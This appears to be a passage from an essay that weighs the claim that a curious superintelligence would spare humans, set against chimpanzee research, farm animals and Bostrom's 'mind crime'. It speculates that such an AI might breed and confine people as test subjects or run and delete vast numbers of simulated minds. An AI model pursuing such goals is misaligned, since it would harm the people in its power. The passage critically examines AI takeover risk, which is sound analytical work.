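In 2011 the Institute of Medicine judged most research on chimpanzees unnecessary. Its committee considered whether the knowledge mattered for public health and whether scientists could get it another way, including from human volunteers. The members split evenly on whether work on a hepatitis C vaccine still required chimpanzees. Two years later NIH announced that it would end most of its chimpanzee research, according to FOX 7 Austin's *NIH-owned chimpanzees at Texas facility to be relocated to Louisiana federal sanctuary* (2026).

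In 2013 NIH owned about 360 chimpanzees. It planned to retire most of them and keep up to 50 in case a new disease or an unforeseen question required them. In November 2015 it gave up this reserve as well, because demand for research on them had fallen so far. The US government had listed captive chimpanzees as endangered that June, so researchers needed a permit for any experiment that might harm one, and NIH knew of nobody who had applied.

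If scientific interest had been the animals' only protection, NIH would have had no reason to feed them after that. They survived because Congress had forbidden killing them to save money, and because taxpayers and donors paid for their keep. According to The Texas Tribune, NIH paid about $57 a day for each of its chimpanzees at the Keeling Center, a University of Texas facility in Bastrop, and about $41 at Chimp Haven, where private donations covered a quarter of the cost of care. If the $41 was the other three quarters, the full cost at Chimp Haven was about $55 a day, nearly the same as in Texas. Retiring chimpanzees to Chimp Haven saved NIH money mainly because private donors contributed.

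Retiring the chimpanzees also took much longer than deciding to do it. The Humane Society, an animal welfare group, accused some in the research community of trying to stop the transfers. The staff in Texas argued that their old and arthritic animals were getting specialised care they couldn't get elsewhere. In 2019 NIH decided that some chimpanzees at a base in New Mexico were too frail to move. The Independent reported that NIH reversed this in 2024 after learning that many of their keepers were about to retire and would be hard to replace. Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center to Louisiana* (2026) reports that the last group will start to leave Texas in early 2027, more than eleven years after NIH decided to retire them all.

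Chimpanzees now get far better treatment than other laboratory animals. In the same 2015 statement, NIH said it would continue to value, support and conduct research on other primates. Researchers usually kill mice when a study ends, and no legislature has funded a sanctuary for them on the scale of Chimp Haven.

### Does the chimpanzee comparison favour Musk?

Elon Musk argues that a truth-seeking AI would find people too interesting to destroy. In his February 2026 interview he gave chimpanzees as a reassuring example, saying that humans could wipe them out but have chosen not to. In an older interview with Axios he used them as a warning. He said that when one primate became much smarter than the others, it pushed them all into a very small habitat, so that few gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain.

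The decline of wild chimpanzees supports the warning. Conservationists estimate that 170,000 to 300,000 are left, and they think there were far more a century ago. In 2017 Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues estimated that the western subspecies had declined by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, or about 6.5% a year. Hunting, farming, logging and disease caused this decline while laws protected the animals and scientists all over the world were fascinated by them. At the same rate, a human population of eight billion would fall to 1.6 billion in 24 years.

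Mountain gorillas are a better example for Musk. Their number has grown from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000 now. Guards and vets look after many of them, and Rwanda charges foreign tourists $1,500 for a permit to spend an hour with a family of gorillas. So a wish to watch animals can pay for their protection, which is roughly what Musk hopes for. But the tourists care how the gorillas live. They want to see healthy gorillas living freely, and many would be upset to learn that the gorillas were suffering.

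Scientific interest has also protected wild chimpanzees. In *Pandemic Human Viruses Cause Decline of Endangered Great Apes*, Köndgen and colleagues (2008) found much less poaching around a research site in Ivory Coast, but also that chimpanzees there had died in outbreaks of common human respiratory viruses caught from people. Studying animals can therefore protect them from worse dangers and still kill some of them by accident.

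Research probably helped chimpanzees most by changing how people felt about them. After Jane Goodall began watching them at Gombe in Tanzania in 1960, people learned that they make tools, have friendships and mourn. Similarly, The Economist points out that monkeys' closeness to humans makes them useful test subjects and also makes experiments on them especially abhorrent to many people. Knowing more about chimpanzees led people to protect them only because people could already feel sympathy, whereas an AI could make the same discoveries about us without feeling anything.

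Some people oppose animal research for reasons other than sympathy. Anthony Bellotti, a Republican operative, runs an American campaign that attacks it as a waste of public money. "I don't care about the science", he told The Economist. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) describes how this kind of political pressure, together with flat funding, now threatens the roughly seven national centres that keep monkeys for research. Bellotti's campaign may spare future monkeys from experiments, but it gives nobody a reason to look after the monkeys already in the centres.

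### Watching people or experimenting on them

The most hopeful version of the learning argument is that an AI that wanted to know how human societies develop without interference would have a strong reason to leave them alone.

But an AI that only wanted undisturbed data would let epidemics, famines and wars run their course. When a disease that looked like polio struck the Gombe chimpanzees in 1966, Goodall's team gave them vaccine hidden in bananas, because they cared more about the animals than about a perfectly natural record.

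The AI might also want to rerun the past. To see how a species gets from farming to computers, it could set up many societies at the farming stage, in sealed habitats or simulations. In most societies before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and the AI could let this happen in each of its societies. A commenter in the LessWrong exchange about alien minds argued that an AI's scientific interest would protect neither the quality nor the length of its subjects' lives, and that an interest in history suggests their lives would be short and bad.

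Experiments would push the AI towards control. Suppose that it wants to know whether some change in upbringing affects how well people cooperate, and compares two groups. A common rule of thumb for the number of people it needs in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group and δ is the difference that the AI wants to detect. This gives it an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If scores vary by 10 points and the difference is 2 points, it needs 400 people in each group. If it breeds people who are genetically alike and raises them in identical rooms, it might cut the variation to 5 points, and then it needs only 100.

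Laboratories use inbred mice partly because experiments need fewer animals when the animals are alike. An AI trying to save resources would have the same reason to control whom people had children with and how those children grew up. If it took this too far, though, its results might not hold for people with other genes or upbringings. If it was studying the variety of evolved minds, it would want varied people, but it could get that variety by keeping several separate strains, as laboratories do with mice.

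Good treatment sometimes improves the data. In 2010 Jane Hurst and Rebecca West reported that mice were less anxious if their handlers carried them in a tunnel or in cupped hands instead of lifting them by the tail. Anxious mice explore less, so a scientist who lifts mice by the tail may end up measuring fear instead of memory. An AI that studied friendship or invention would likewise have to allow its subjects some safety and freedom. But a study of fear would require frightened people, and the AI could give its subjects only as much safety and freedom as each study required.

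How an AI's questions would affect the people it kept can be put roughly like this:

| What the AI wants to know | What it would probably keep | What life might be like |
|---|---|---|
| How societies develop without interference | Large, separate societies | Free, but with nobody to stop a disaster |
| How history might have gone | Many societies at earlier stages | As hard and short as it was in the past |
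| What causes a particular behaviour | Small groups that it breeds and controls | Whatever the experiment requires |
| How people react to something new | A small, varied group | Perhaps comfortable between tests |

Only the study in the first row resembles the future that defenders of the learning argument usually have in mind, and it would also use the most land and energy. To save resources, the AI would consider whether a smaller study could answer the same question.

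### Chickens and cattle

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to a farm. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they point out that humans still have no better way to make eggs than to keep chickens. Farmers who mainly wanted the eggs put hens in very unpleasant conditions because this was the cheapest way to produce eggs. They also changed the birds, so hens now lay faster than hens did a thousand years ago, and some chickens bred for meat grow such large breasts that they can't walk. Cattle farmers decide which animals may mate, even when they know their cattle well.

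The comparison with farmed animals is a serious objection to the version of the argument in which people supply training data, and a weaker one to the version in which they are specimens. An AI that wanted as much human text as possible might breed people who talked constantly and house them with as few resources as it could. An AI studying how evolved minds work would ruin its subject by doing this, because people bred to talk would be poor evidence about the minds evolution produces.

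Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some farms treat chickens better than they used to because people who dislike cruelty have put pressure on them. Wanting cheap eggs doesn't lead anyone to care about the hens' welfare. The reformers also needed some power, which they had as voters and customers. People under a superintelligence would have no votes or money that mattered to it, so any pressure to treat them well would have to come from the AI's own concern for them or from another powerful AI that cared.

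Humans keep farm animals partly because they can't yet build a replacement, and people might not have that protection from a superintelligence. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, an interviewer suggests that an AI might treat people as people treat animals, ignoring most of them and harming those in its way. Yudkowsky replies that humans are smarter than chickens but not yet better designers than evolution. Nobody can build a machine that turns grass into meat as well as a cow does. Companies are already trying to make beef without cows, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there would be far fewer cows if they succeeded.

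### Mind crime

An AI that replaced its human subjects with simulations might still have subjects it could mistreat. Bostrom explained in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be conscious, and then whatever the AI did to it would matter morally. He called harm of this kind "mind crime".

Bostrom gives an example close to the learning argument, in which an AI could create trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology, expose them to various conditions and study their reactions. When it had nothing more to learn from them, it might delete them, much as scientists kill laboratory rats at the end of an experiment. The AI could do this without being cruel if it wanted accurate predictions and didn't care who suffered in producing them.

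The number of simulated people could be enormous because simulations are easy to copy. If an AI looked for a rare invention by running 4.6 million simulated societies of a million people each, it would create 4.6 trillion simulated people, or 575 times as many as are alive now. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the simulations were conscious, the expected number of conscious people among them would be 46 billion. An AI that studied living people might need only a few thousand. Replacing living people with simulations could therefore greatly increase the suffering.

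The AI wouldn't always need that much detail. Language models that imitate survey answers don't copy anyone's brain, and few people think these models suffer the hardships of the people they imitate. An AI trying to save computing power would use the crudest model that answered its question. It would need detailed emulations mainly for situations that nobody had recorded, which could include some of the most unpleasant ones.

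In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a test he called a "nonperson predicate", which would pass a computation only if it was certainly not a person. It could reject many harmless programs, but it must never pass a conscious one. An AI that cared about suffering could use it to decide which simulations were safe to run. Nobody has found such a test that would still let an AI build useful models of people, partly because nobody agrees on what makes something conscious.

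### Could a simulated person suffer?

Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers defends this view by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour never changes. If chips couldn't support experience, her experience would fade or suddenly vanish along the way, while she kept sincerely insisting that nothing had happened. Chalmers finds this very implausible.

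The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a process is not the same as reproducing it. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a model of a brain to feel pain. Functionalists can reply that a simulated calculator really does add, and that feeling is more like addition than like rain.

Some scientific theories also imply that the hardware matters. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Under this theory, an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain, though a computer with a different physical design might have a great deal.

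Experiments on simulated people would be unlikely to settle whether they feel pain. An accurate emulation of a person will complain of pain whenever the person would have. Searle and Chalmers would both predict the complaint and disagree only about whether anyone was in pain. An AI whose only goal was to predict human behavior would have no reason to find out who was right.
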